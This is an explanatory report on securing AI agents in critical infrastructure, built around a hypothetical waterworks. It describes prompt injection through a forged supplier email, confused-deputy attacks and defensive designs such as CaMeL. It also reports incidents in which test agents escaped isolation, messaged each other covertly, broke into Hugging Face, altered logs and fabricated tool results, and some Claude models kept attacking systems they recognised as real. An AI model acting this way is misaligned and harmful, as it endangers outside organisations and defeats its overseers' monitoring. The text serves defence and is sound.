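# Secure-by-design principles for AI in critical infrastructure: limited autonomy, verified inputs and human oversight

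## The three principles and the ways AI can figure in an attack on infrastructure

Critical infrastructure includes power grids, waterworks, pipelines, hospitals and other systems that a country cannot do without for long. US law defines it as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. This definition is quoted in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Much of this infrastructure depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Engineers have used statistical models and machine learning around that equipment for many years. Large language models (LLMs), which respond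 to ordinary text, are newer there, as are AI agents, systems in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools.

Since 2023, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia and several allies have repeatedly published guidance on using AI systems safely. Three measures recur: limits on what an AI system may do on its own, checks on the information it acts on, and a person who approves any action with serious consequences. How much protection these measures provide depends on how a plant works and where in it the AI is used.

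### How a waterworks runs

An imaginary small-town utility draws water from a well, adds chlorine to kill germs and pumps the treated water up to a hilltop tank, from which it flows down to the houses. A gauge measures the level in the tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs a stored program, compares that level with a target, the set point, and starts or stops the main pumps to hold it. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this arrangement as a control loop in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security. A sensor reports to a controller, which sends commands to an actuator, the valve, switch or motor that does the physical work. Such loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes, often too fast for people to keep up, and no person approves each cycle.

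Chlorine dosing is simpler. A second PLC runs the dosing pump in proportion to the flow of water, at the dose the operator has entered, whether or not that dose is right. A meter downstream measures how much chlorine the water contains. The operator monitors the process and enters new settings on a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI). Because the well, the treatment plant and the tank are some distance apart, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system links them. Its control centre collects readings from each site at fixed intervals (NIST gives five seconds and sixty seconds as examples) and can send new settings back. A database called the historian stores past readings.

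An intruder may therefore be able to harm the town without touching a pump, by changing one number on the operator's screen, because the PLC holds to a wrong setting as steadily as to a right one. The screen is also less isolated than it looks. The utility has an office network for email, billing and maintenance tickets, and in one example layout from NIST, the company network reaches every control centre and staff can troubleshoot field sites remotely.

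Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The town has a modest version, a second chlorine meter that cuts power to the dosing pump when chlorine rises above a fixed level, regardless of the PLC's commands.

### Where AI sits in the plant

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which numbers the layers of a plant from 0, the devices that interact directly with the physical process, to 5, the company's business systems. Nine agencies from seven countries used the model to map uses of AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The table below shows where they placed each use, with the town's own equipment in the last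 column.

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | AI uses in CISA's guidance | At the town utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Tank gauge, chlorine meters, pumps |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state | The two PLCs |
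| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | Models that catch early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | The operator's screen |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Maintenance prediction; recommendations to operators | The historian |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company IT | Agents and LLMs for workflow; threat detection across plant and office data | Email, maintenance tickets, the AI agent |

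Predictive models, which estimate a number or flag an anomaly, are found mostly at levels 0 to 3. LLMs belong mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant has exported. The agencies present this as a description of established and possible uses, not a rule about where AI may be used. Elsewhere in the document, they say that LLMs "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions for OT because they can invent plausible falsehoods.

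Equipment makers have begun to ship devices with built-in AI, some of which need an internet connection to function, so a routine purchase can bring AI into the lower levels. AI software that runs only in the office can also influence those levels through its advice.

The town's AI agent is an example of the second kind of blurring. It runs on the business network, where it reads a copy of the sensor history, maintenance tickets and supplier emails, and uses them to propose changes to the pumps and the chlorine dose. If the chemical supplier writes that the next delivery will be stronger than usual, the agent calculates that the dosing pump should run more slowly and sends a proposal, with its reasons, to the operator's screen. If the operator accepts, the new dose goes to the PLC. This helps a utility with few staff, but it also connects an email inbox at level 4 to a chemical pump at level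 0, with only the operator's click in between.

### What the three principles mean

Constrained autonomy means limiting what an AI system can do without further permission and enforcing those limits outside the model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, warns that LLM agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. Telling the town's agent never to command the dosing pump is therefore weaker protection than giving it no connection to the pump. This follows the older security rule of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its present task needs. The agent needs to read sensor history, but it doesn't need to write to the historian, let alone to a PLC.

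An input is verifiable if someone can check its origin, its integrity or its agreement with other evidence before an AI system acts on it. For the supplier's message, that would mean checking whether the supplier sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether the label on the drums gives the same strength. The provenance of data or a model is the record of where it came from and what people have done to it since. Data with good provenance can still be wrong, because an honest supplier can mistype a concentration and a genuine sensor can drift. CISA and its partners therefore want plant staff to be able to check an AI system's output against other instruments and against what they see and hear themselves.

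The third principle, a human in the loop, requires a person to approve an action before it happens. NIST uses the phrase more loosely for monitoring systems in which a sensor raises an alarm and a person goes to look, with no approval involved. For AI agents, the stricter meaning is the important one, as is who decides when approval is necessary. Under the May 2026 guidance, the designer or operator makes that decision, never the agent.

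### Where the advice came from

Secure-by-design principles predate their application to AI. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), published in April of that year by CISA and partner agencies in six other countries, set out a general policy of building protection into a product from the start, so that its safety does not depend on later additions by the user. The agencies objected that manufacturers sold flawed software, issued fixes afterwards and left customers to install them at their own expense. They compared built-in security with the seatbelts that come in every new car. Their principles called on companies to take responsibility for customers' security, be open about flaws, and put senior executives in charge of the matter. The practical tactics they recommended included defence in depth, which means arranging protections so that the failure of one does not compromise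 the whole system. They gave narrow user privileges as an example. Limits on AI agents derive from the idea of defence in depth. The agencies also conceded that products built this way would still have vulnerabilities.

The British and American agencies extended the policy to AI in November 2023 with their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The announcement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *UK develops new global guidelines for AI security*, refers to a speech that June in which the NCSC's chief executive, Lindy Cameron, warned against having to retrofit security into AI systems in years to come. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of an AI system. The section on operation deals with logging, monitoring and managing updates, according to ASD's ACSC (2023). CISA (2023) described the main audience as providers of AI systems,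 including those who build on another company's model, so a water utility that only buys an agent was a secondary audience.

That changed with the OT guidance of December 2025, which addresses the owners and operators of plants directly. Its four headings are to understand AI, to consider whether the plant needs it, to set up governance, and to build in oversight and failsafes. The three measures appear throughout its detailed advice. CISA and the other agencies tell operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual running. They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no standing connection into the plant. They also distinguish passive systems, whose recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes, from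 active ones that influence control directly, where a problem can escalate before anyone notices. The town's agent is passive in this sense as long as the operator really checks its recommendations before approving them.

The May 2026 guidance is stricter about agents, although it is written for office IT and refers readers to the December document for OT governance. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend never granting an agent broad or unrestricted access and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out any agent involved in chlorine dosing. The utility could reply that its agent only makes proposals, which are low-risk because a person decides whether to act on them. That reply is fair only if the operator has the time and evidence to judge each proposal and has not come to accept them by habit. The agencies also recommend filtering and validating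 everything an agent reads, though they say that strong controls of this kind can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

The most recent of these documents is a statement that the Australian Signals Directorate, the parent body of the Australian centre, issued on 24 July 2026. ASD (2026) recommends a secure-by-design approach to agents that starts with minimum permissions and human approval for high-impact actions, and expands autonomy only as confidence grows. It covers input checks more briefly. Its list of recommendations includes validating third-party tools and dependencies, and a later passage adds securing user inputs and data sources, but it does not address whether a reading from a pump or a tank is true. All of this advice is voluntary.

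### Three routes to harm

AI can lead to the same damage, such as a dangerous dose of chlorine, in three ways, and the measures do not work equally well against all three.

An attacker may subvert the operator's own AI. The best-known technique is prompt injection, which places text in material an AI model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. A forged supplier email could include an instruction for the town's agent to raise the dose and describe the change as routine. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing case in which a company lets an agent handle contracts and payments. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's excessive privileges. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because the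 actions came from a trusted agent.

A simpler version of the attack uses no hidden instruction. The forged email states that the next delivery will be half the usual strength, and the agent, working as designed, proposes doubling the dose. A filter for suspicious commands would not catch this email, but checking the drum labels would show whether its claim is true.

Attackers can also use their own AI, even against a target that uses none. A model can help them write a convincing message to an employee, look for flaws in remote-access software or understand an unfamiliar controller. Some attackers will use a commercial service, whose provider may notice and cut them off. Others can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In either case, the utility has no control over the model's permissions, inputs or approvals.

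An AI system can also exceed its task with no attacker involved. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that, given the goal of maximising a system's uptime, disables security updates because they cause restarts. If the town's agent had the goal of cutting the electricity bill, it might propose letting the tank run almost empty each evening until the cheap night rate begins, which would leave little water for fighting a fire.

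A real incident in 2026 went much further. OpenAI was testing the maximum hacking ability of a group of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. According to ASD, the models looked for the test's solution outside the test itself. They escaped their intended environment and reached the internet, in part by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, and ASD cautions that the episode does not reflect ordinary deployment. The incident is good evidence of what models of that generation could do in pursuit of a goal, but we can infer little from it about how often a deployed agent would try something similar.

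The episode also shows that the same incident can involve a different route for each organisation. For OpenAI, its own system had exceeded its task, while for Hugging Face, an outside AI had broken in. Hugging Face needed the same defence whether or not a malicious human was behind the AI. A waterworks could be in the same position as Hugging Face.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, made a similar division in its April 2024 guidelines for infrastructure owners. SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* lists the three categories as attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. GAO traces them to a preliminary list that CISA drew up in December 2023. The first category corresponds to the attacker's own AI, except that DHS also includes the planning of physical attacks. The second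 corresponds to subversion but is broader, since Reed's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* includes attacks that only interrupt an AI service, which would hurt a plant whose staff had forgotten how to manage without it.

The fit is loosest in the remaining category, failures in design and implementation, which covers every kind of malfunction, such as a model that grows less accurate as the plant's pumps age, or one that raises so many false alarms that operators stop checking them. Reed lists autonomy among the common failures, along with brittleness and inscrutability, and autonomy comes closest to an AI system exceeding its task. That narrower case is worth treating separately because the remedy differs. Better data and retraining may fix a model that has drifted, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal needs limits on what it can access.

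GAO examined the first 17 official assessments of AI risk to US infrastructure sectors and found that none had measured both how likely a harmful event was and how much damage it would do.

Which protections help the town depends on how AI is involved. Tight permissions, checks on the supplier's email and an attentive operator can all help stop the agent from setting a dangerous chlorine dose, whether a forger has misled it or it has overreached unprompted. An intruder who uses AI to steal the operator's remote-access password bypasses the agent and changes the dose from the operator's own screen. The remaining protection is then the second chlorine meter, which can cut power to the pump.

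## Limiting what an AI agent has permission to do

An AI agent acts through tools, which are programs that each do one job, such as fetching readings or sending a message. The model only requests an action, and ordinary software carries it out. A utility can enforce limits in that software, because it applies the same rules whatever the model has read or concluded.

### One request, six checks

To submit its proposal to lower the chlorine dose before a stronger delivery on Thursday, the town agent calls a tool that places it in the operator's queue. The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners has dozens of bullet points on permissions. For a call like this one, the main points amount to six checks.

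The server behind the tool first checks which agent is calling. Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, a secret key with a certificate that ties the key to a name, and agent and server prove their identities to each other before they exchange anything else. The server then refuses any caller that is not listed in a register of approved agents and their roles. These checks stop another program on the office network from filing proposals in the agent's name. They also keep the agent's actions distinguishable from those of the staff, which CISA and its partners want in plant logs. If a small utility lets the agent log in with an employee's account to avoid extra work, nobody can tell afterwards whether the employee or the agent made a change.

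An agent whose identity has been verified still needs limits on what it may do. For this job, it receives a short-lived credential, a digital pass that lets it submit a proposal and expires when the job ends. A stolen copy is useless after that. The agencies warn against permanent keys shared by several agents, because a single theft exposes every service the key opens. A utility that must keep longer-lasting keys can follow RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist from an American research institute that recommends encryption and a dedicated key manager.

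The next control is a list of approved tools, which includes the proposal tool, in a version the utility has examined, but no tool that writes to a PLC. Without such a list, the model would choose tools based on their descriptions, and according to ASD's ACSC and its partners, models more often select tools with persuasive descriptions. Attackers can also publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a genuine tool's. The list prevents the agent from using such tools, as long as someone maintains it.

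A central policy server then decides whether to allow the call. For every call, it checks the agent's role, the person the agent is acting for and the requested action against the utility's current rules. If the manager suspends dose proposals at noon because a chlorine meter is out for repair, a call at 12:05 fails, even if the same call succeeded at 11:00.

The agent runs in an isolated environment, a separate physical or virtual machine that connects only to the services the agent needs. Isolation matters most when another check has failed. Someone who takes over the agent can reach the proposal queue and the copied sensor data, but not the payroll system or another agent.

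Finally, the server records the call, with its time, inputs and result, in a log that the agent cannot write to, so an intruder who controls the agent cannot use the agent to erase the evidence. The log lets staff reconstruct what happened, but it does not block anything. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

A forged email that gives a false strength for the next delivery can still get through all six, because the genuine agent then uses a valid credential and an approved tool to make the kind of proposal it is supposed to make. Permissions limit what a misled agent can do, but they do not ensure that its information is true.

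### Confused deputies and outdated permissions

Security engineers call a trusted program a confused deputy when someone with fewer permissions misuses it to do what they could not do themselves. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and has broad write access to a company's computers. An insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider does not have permission to delete the logs, but the agent does, and nothing checks the request against the insider's permissions. A billing clerk at the waterworks who can message the agent should not be able to use it to propose a chlorine dose.

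The agencies' purchasing scenario, in which an attacker reaches contracts and payments through a minor tool, is another example of a confused deputy. To reduce friction, the company had given its agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and had reviewed those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents came to rely on its output and trust its actions. A credential limited to one purchase would have reduced the damage, and a new policy check before payment might have caught a payment that no employee had requested.

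Permissions also tend to grow, which the agencies call scope creep. Their examples are a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Often nobody intends to create such an agent. The town's agent might start with permission to read maintenance tickets, then gain permission to close them, and later to order chemicals while the purchasing clerk is on leave. If it keeps that permission after the clerk returns, a single forged email could influence both the strength of the chlorine that arrives and the dose the agent proposes.

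To prevent this, the agencies recommend granting extra rights for one subtask at a time and revoking them as soon as it ends. They also recommend forbidding agents to change their own privileges and letting an agent delegate a task only with approval, or with an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Regular audits can catch problems that these rules don't prevent.

In other cases, a permission was correct when it was checked, but the software keeps relying on it after it is out of date. The same guidance illustrates this with a support-desk scenario. An agent sorts customers' tickets and retrieves their account details. The company connects a scheduling component from another supplier without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent relies on its stored authorisations and makes sensitive account changes that should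 each have required a new check. Weak separation between agents then lets the attacker reach those handling billing and refunds. Checking authorisation for each call could have interrupted the account changes, and isolating the agents could have kept the attacker from reaching the others. Both scenarios are hypothetical, so they show how such failures can unfold but not how common they are.

Checking every call makes the policy server another component that can fail. The agencies recommend that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when a situation is uncertain. A waterworks can tolerate such a stop as long as the agent only advises, because the PLCs keep the pumps running without it.

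### Sending data out with no way back in

All six checks depend on software, which may have flaws. A plant can also arrange its network so that an agent has no route into the plant. In a push-based design, a computer inside the plant periodically copies readings to the business network, where the AI reads them. When data must cross into business networks, CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer and a holding area whose contents staff can audit.

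Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners apply the same idea to every connection a plant has. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, they advise that all connections should start inside the plant, so that it never has to accept incoming ones. A pump manufacturer that needs remote access should connect to a broker, an intermediary system in a separate network zone, which relays the traffic under supervision. Staff should open such a connection only when someone needs it. The agencies present these as goals rather than minimum requirements, knowing that many plants have old equipment and little money.

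Data can flow both ways over a connection, whichever side starts it. A web browser, for example, starts a connection to request a page and receives the page over that same connection. So a plant computer that starts every connection itself can still receive a harmful reply. A data diode prevents this because it is a hardware link with no return channel.

By this standard, the town's agent has a weak point, because its accepted proposals travel from the office network to the PLC. Under a strict push-based design, the proposal would appear on an office computer and the operator would type the new dose into the plant's own screen. This would take a little longer and allow typing errors, but an attacker who took over the agent could then affect the plant only by misleading the operator.

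| Use of AI at the waterworks | With strictly one-way data | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting pump failures | Permitted | Past readings are enough, and staff arrange the repair |
| Alerting staff to odd chlorine readings | Permitted | The alert can go to a phone or office computer, slightly late |
| Advising on the chlorine dose | Permitted if the operator enters the dose by hand | No command crosses the network |
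| Running a pump briefly to test a theory about a fault | Ruled out | A command would have to enter the plant |
| Adjusting pumps continuously from the office or a cloud service | Ruled out | Control needs a standing path inward |
| Equipment whose built-in AI needs constant contact with the maker's servers | Ruled out | The replies come back into the plant |

The permitted uses include much of what plants currently want from AI. In a hypothetical example from CISA and its partners, a company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, so a one-minute delay in the data hardly matters. Small models inside the PLCs are also unaffected because they need no connection to the office network. The design mainly excludes AI that controls equipment from outside, a use the agencies already want plants to limit.

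The copied data also need protection, because a one-way link protects the plant from the agent but does not stop someone from stealing the copy. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can use a central store of operational data to plan a more precise attack on the equipment.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 tested isolation against much stronger models than a waterworks is likely to use. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, it described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet connection, but they needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these through an internal service that kept copies of public packages. OpenAI had assumed that the agents could not get beyond this service.

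However, the service itself could reach the internet, and it had flaws nobody knew about. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped through it on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories, among other things. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the culprit, lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several service credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public.

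OpenAI's environment also lacked some of the six checks. Many agents shared one credential for the package service, and from May agents used it to leave one another messages there. They did not need to exploit a flaw to do this, because a permission meant for fetching software also let them communicate. Between late June and early July, agents gained administrator rights over the service and eventually overloaded it. OpenAI took the affected copy offline, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaw it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents were exchanging messages by a new method and had reached the internet through a different flaw, so better credentials alone would not have contained them.

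OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. There was another warning on 27 June, when a monitoring alert led staff to the misuse of the package service, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its own systems before OpenAI did, and published its account on 16 July. OpenAI received the alert that led it to the connection on 19 July.

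Logs later allowed Hugging Face to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. With AI, this took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also meant it did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

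*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found when they examined about 1,300 transcripts, including whether the agents had tampered with their records. Some 1,200 agents used the message system and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents altered some logs within their reach, but the investigators did not see them change the source of the transcripts, which supports keeping logs where an agent cannot write. However, more than 7% of the transcripts contained false tool results that agents had deliberately produced, all of them in easily noticed tests, so a log can contain false entries even if nobody has altered it. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw. This is hard to reconcile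 with the 7% figure unless the two accounts refer to different records. A utility would be safer recording each action at the server that receives it, outside the agent's environment.

When OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents in July, it stopped the tests and cut the research environment off from the package service, which it later removed from that environment. It has since been restricting outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations and has barred high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly. Code from such work must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, which the code should be unable to change. OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would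 have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it reached that conclusion already knowing how the incident unfolded.

OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than a hundred when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Most utilities would be using this version, but they would still need a boundary on what agents can do, because if one agent found a way to attack, many others could use it too. In July, hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours.

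The tests pushed agents towards the boundary. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A deployed agent may also face a job that it cannot finish with the permissions it has. It needs an easy way to stop and report the problem. Staff should look into repeated refusals by the policy server, because they may be the first sign that an agent is trying other ways to finish the job.

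OpenAI supplied most of these results, which is a reason for caution. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security staff, advised treating the first disclosure as marketing until someone corroborated it. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts have since corroborated the intrusion and much of the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt notes that the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs, so this corroboration does not cover the fixes. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

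A waterworks may be vulnerable through a service that its plant shares with a wider network. OpenAI's package service had much in common with the brokers that NCSC and its partners recommend, since it stood between a restricted zone and a wider network and passed on approved traffic. Under the British guidance, a broker must be actively updated and use modern authentication, but these measures would not have stopped an attack through a flaw unknown to the broker's maker. If the town's agent can reach a broker that can reach the plant, the plant's security depends partly on the broker's security. A data diode between the plant and the copied readings would remove that dependence for the flow of data, but not for any separate connection that suppliers use for maintenance.

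### Anthropic's open test environments

After OpenAI's disclosure, the AI developer Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations' systems. The earliest cases dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

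A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet without the knowledge of Anthropic or Irregular, the company that built the environment. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, and they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Neither company had tested every path to the internet beforehand or watched the logs in real time.

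The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising a real company's systems. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions against drawing a trend from three cases, but an operator cannot count on the model to notice that a boundary is missing.

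A month later, Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its first account had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but this one describes them as both, citing the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

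Anthropic has added a monitor that can block a suspicious action before the tool runs, end the task and alert a person. It has also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers must now block internet access by default, keep the keys to the model's service outside the test environment and verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than saying there is no internet access as earlier prompts did, because the instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

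The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later and much larger search found four models that had reached the open internet, all in evaluations built by the same partner. Utilities depend on suppliers in a similar way. A contractor often sets up the firewall between the office and plant networks and may be the only one who knows its rules.

At a small utility, an open network path that nobody has noticed is probably a more likely problem than an agent that can break through a closed one. Finding such a path costs little. Staff can try to connect from the agent's machine to the plant network and to the internet. They need to consult the plant's operators about the test, because old controllers can react badly to unexpected traffic, and repeat it whenever the network changes.

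## Keeping untrusted text from directing an agent's actions

Anyone who can get a message into the inbox that the town's agent reads can add text to the input of the model that drafts dose proposals. Permissions limit which tools the agent can use, but an outsider may still influence how it uses them.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Older software had a similar weakness. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL, and attackers found they could type fragments of SQL into a web form and have the database execute them. Developers largely solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database never executes it.

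In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's NCSC, David C argues that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model receives one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next one. The developer's rules, the operator's request and a supplier's email are all in that sequence, and nothing in the model's construction makes it treat some parts as instructions and others only as information.

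Developers can train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, mark outside text so that it stands out, or filter incoming messages. These measures make attacks fail more often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and conceal it. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Resistance depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability, so a utility cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

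The contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which someone writing to a waterworks could not. But a forger can send many emails. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of working, 200 emails would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Zverev, Kim and colleagues note in *SPIDES* (2026) that attackers who adapt to a defence have repeatedly defeated defences that only lower the odds of success.

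David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises against using one where the remaining risk is intolerable. David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The chlorine supplier can tell the utility what is in a delivery but has no authority to set the dose, so a model should not be able to set the dose while it processes the supplier's text.

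### Six designs and what each gives up

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state a stricter version for whole systems. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. They assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, so they put the protection in the software around it. They also doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six designs gives up some flexibility.

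The action selector is the most restrictive design. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of commands and never receives the result. If an operator asks how full the tank is, the model picks the command that displays the level. Text hidden in the results cannot reach the model, but the agent also cannot interpret those results, and programmers have to anticipate every command.

In plan-then-execute, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. The town's agent might plan to read the supplier's email, calculate a dose and submit a proposal. A malicious email cannot add a fourth step, such as ordering more chemicals, but it can still change the proposed dose. The agent also cannot change its plan in response to what it reads. If the supplier writes that the delivery has slipped to Monday, the list contains no step for rescheduling.

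Map-reduce suits tasks that involve many documents. A separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a narrow answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. If the utility searches 300 maintenance tickets for leaks this way, a malicious ticket can falsify only its own answer. The method requires work that splits into independent pieces, and because each copy reads only one ticket, none can detect that two tickets describe the same leak.

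The dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The system stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool by name without reading the contents. The privileged model therefore cannot respond to anything unexpected in the text, and an attacker may still control what the variable contains.

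Code-then-execute extends this by having the agent write a complete program, which can include branches and loops. The agent can then handle more complicated jobs, as long as the program covers what the agent will encounter.

The sixth design, context minimisation, guards against malicious requests. After the agent has turned a request into a specific action, the software deletes the request before the model writes its reply. If a resident asks the utility's chatbot about a bill and adds an instruction to promise a refund, the model would write its answer without that instruction in its input. The deletion would also remove the resident's other remarks, so the reply might miss part of the question.

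### How CaMeL handles the supplier's email

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a code-then-execute system that also tracks where every piece of data came from. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the town's operator asks the agent to read the supplier's latest message and propose a dose for Thursday's delivery. A forger has sent an email in the supplier's name, instructing the agent to triple the dose and describe the change as routine.

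The privileged model sees the operator's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, along these lines:

```
email = read_latest_email("chlorine supplier")
strength = ask_quarantined_model("Give the strength in percent", email)
dose = calculate_dose(strength)
submit_proposal(dose)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the forged email and stores it where the privileged model cannot read it. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the email and may well follow its instructions. But the quarantined model has no tools, and the program accepts only a number from it, so it cannot submit a proposal or describe anything as routine. It can still return a false number. If the chlorine solution is normally 12% strength and the model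 returns 4%, the third line calculates a triple dose.

CaMeL's labels address this second danger. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their sources, so the dose's label still lists the email as a source even though the utility's own formula produced the dose.

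Before the last line runs, the interpreter calls a policy, a small function that takes the requested tool call, its inputs and their labels, and either allows the call or refuses it with a reason. One of CaMeL's banking policies lets an agent change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source, such as the user. If the waterworks had a policy that a dose proposal may use only a strength an employee has read from the drums, the interpreter would refuse the forger's dose.

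The policy would also refuse an honest supplier's figure. To keep the agent useful, the utility could have the program ask an employee for the drum reading first. A looser policy could instead let the proposal through with a note on the operator's screen that the strength comes from an unchecked email. CaMeL can enforce either choice, but under the looser policy the operator would have to catch a forged number.

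### Tasks completed, attacks stopped and time spent

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a simulated set of office tools with 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: workspace, banking, Slack messaging and travel booking. It also has 35 attacker goals, which the testers plant as instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agent reads. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 949 attacked runs. Researchers mainly report the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes and the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

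In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran five models with and without CaMeL in each agent. They also measured ordinary performance on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. One task is to identify which sensors on a chiller could help reveal an overheating compressor. In each table cell, the first figure is without CaMeL and the second is with it.

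| Model | Industrial tasks completed | Office tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
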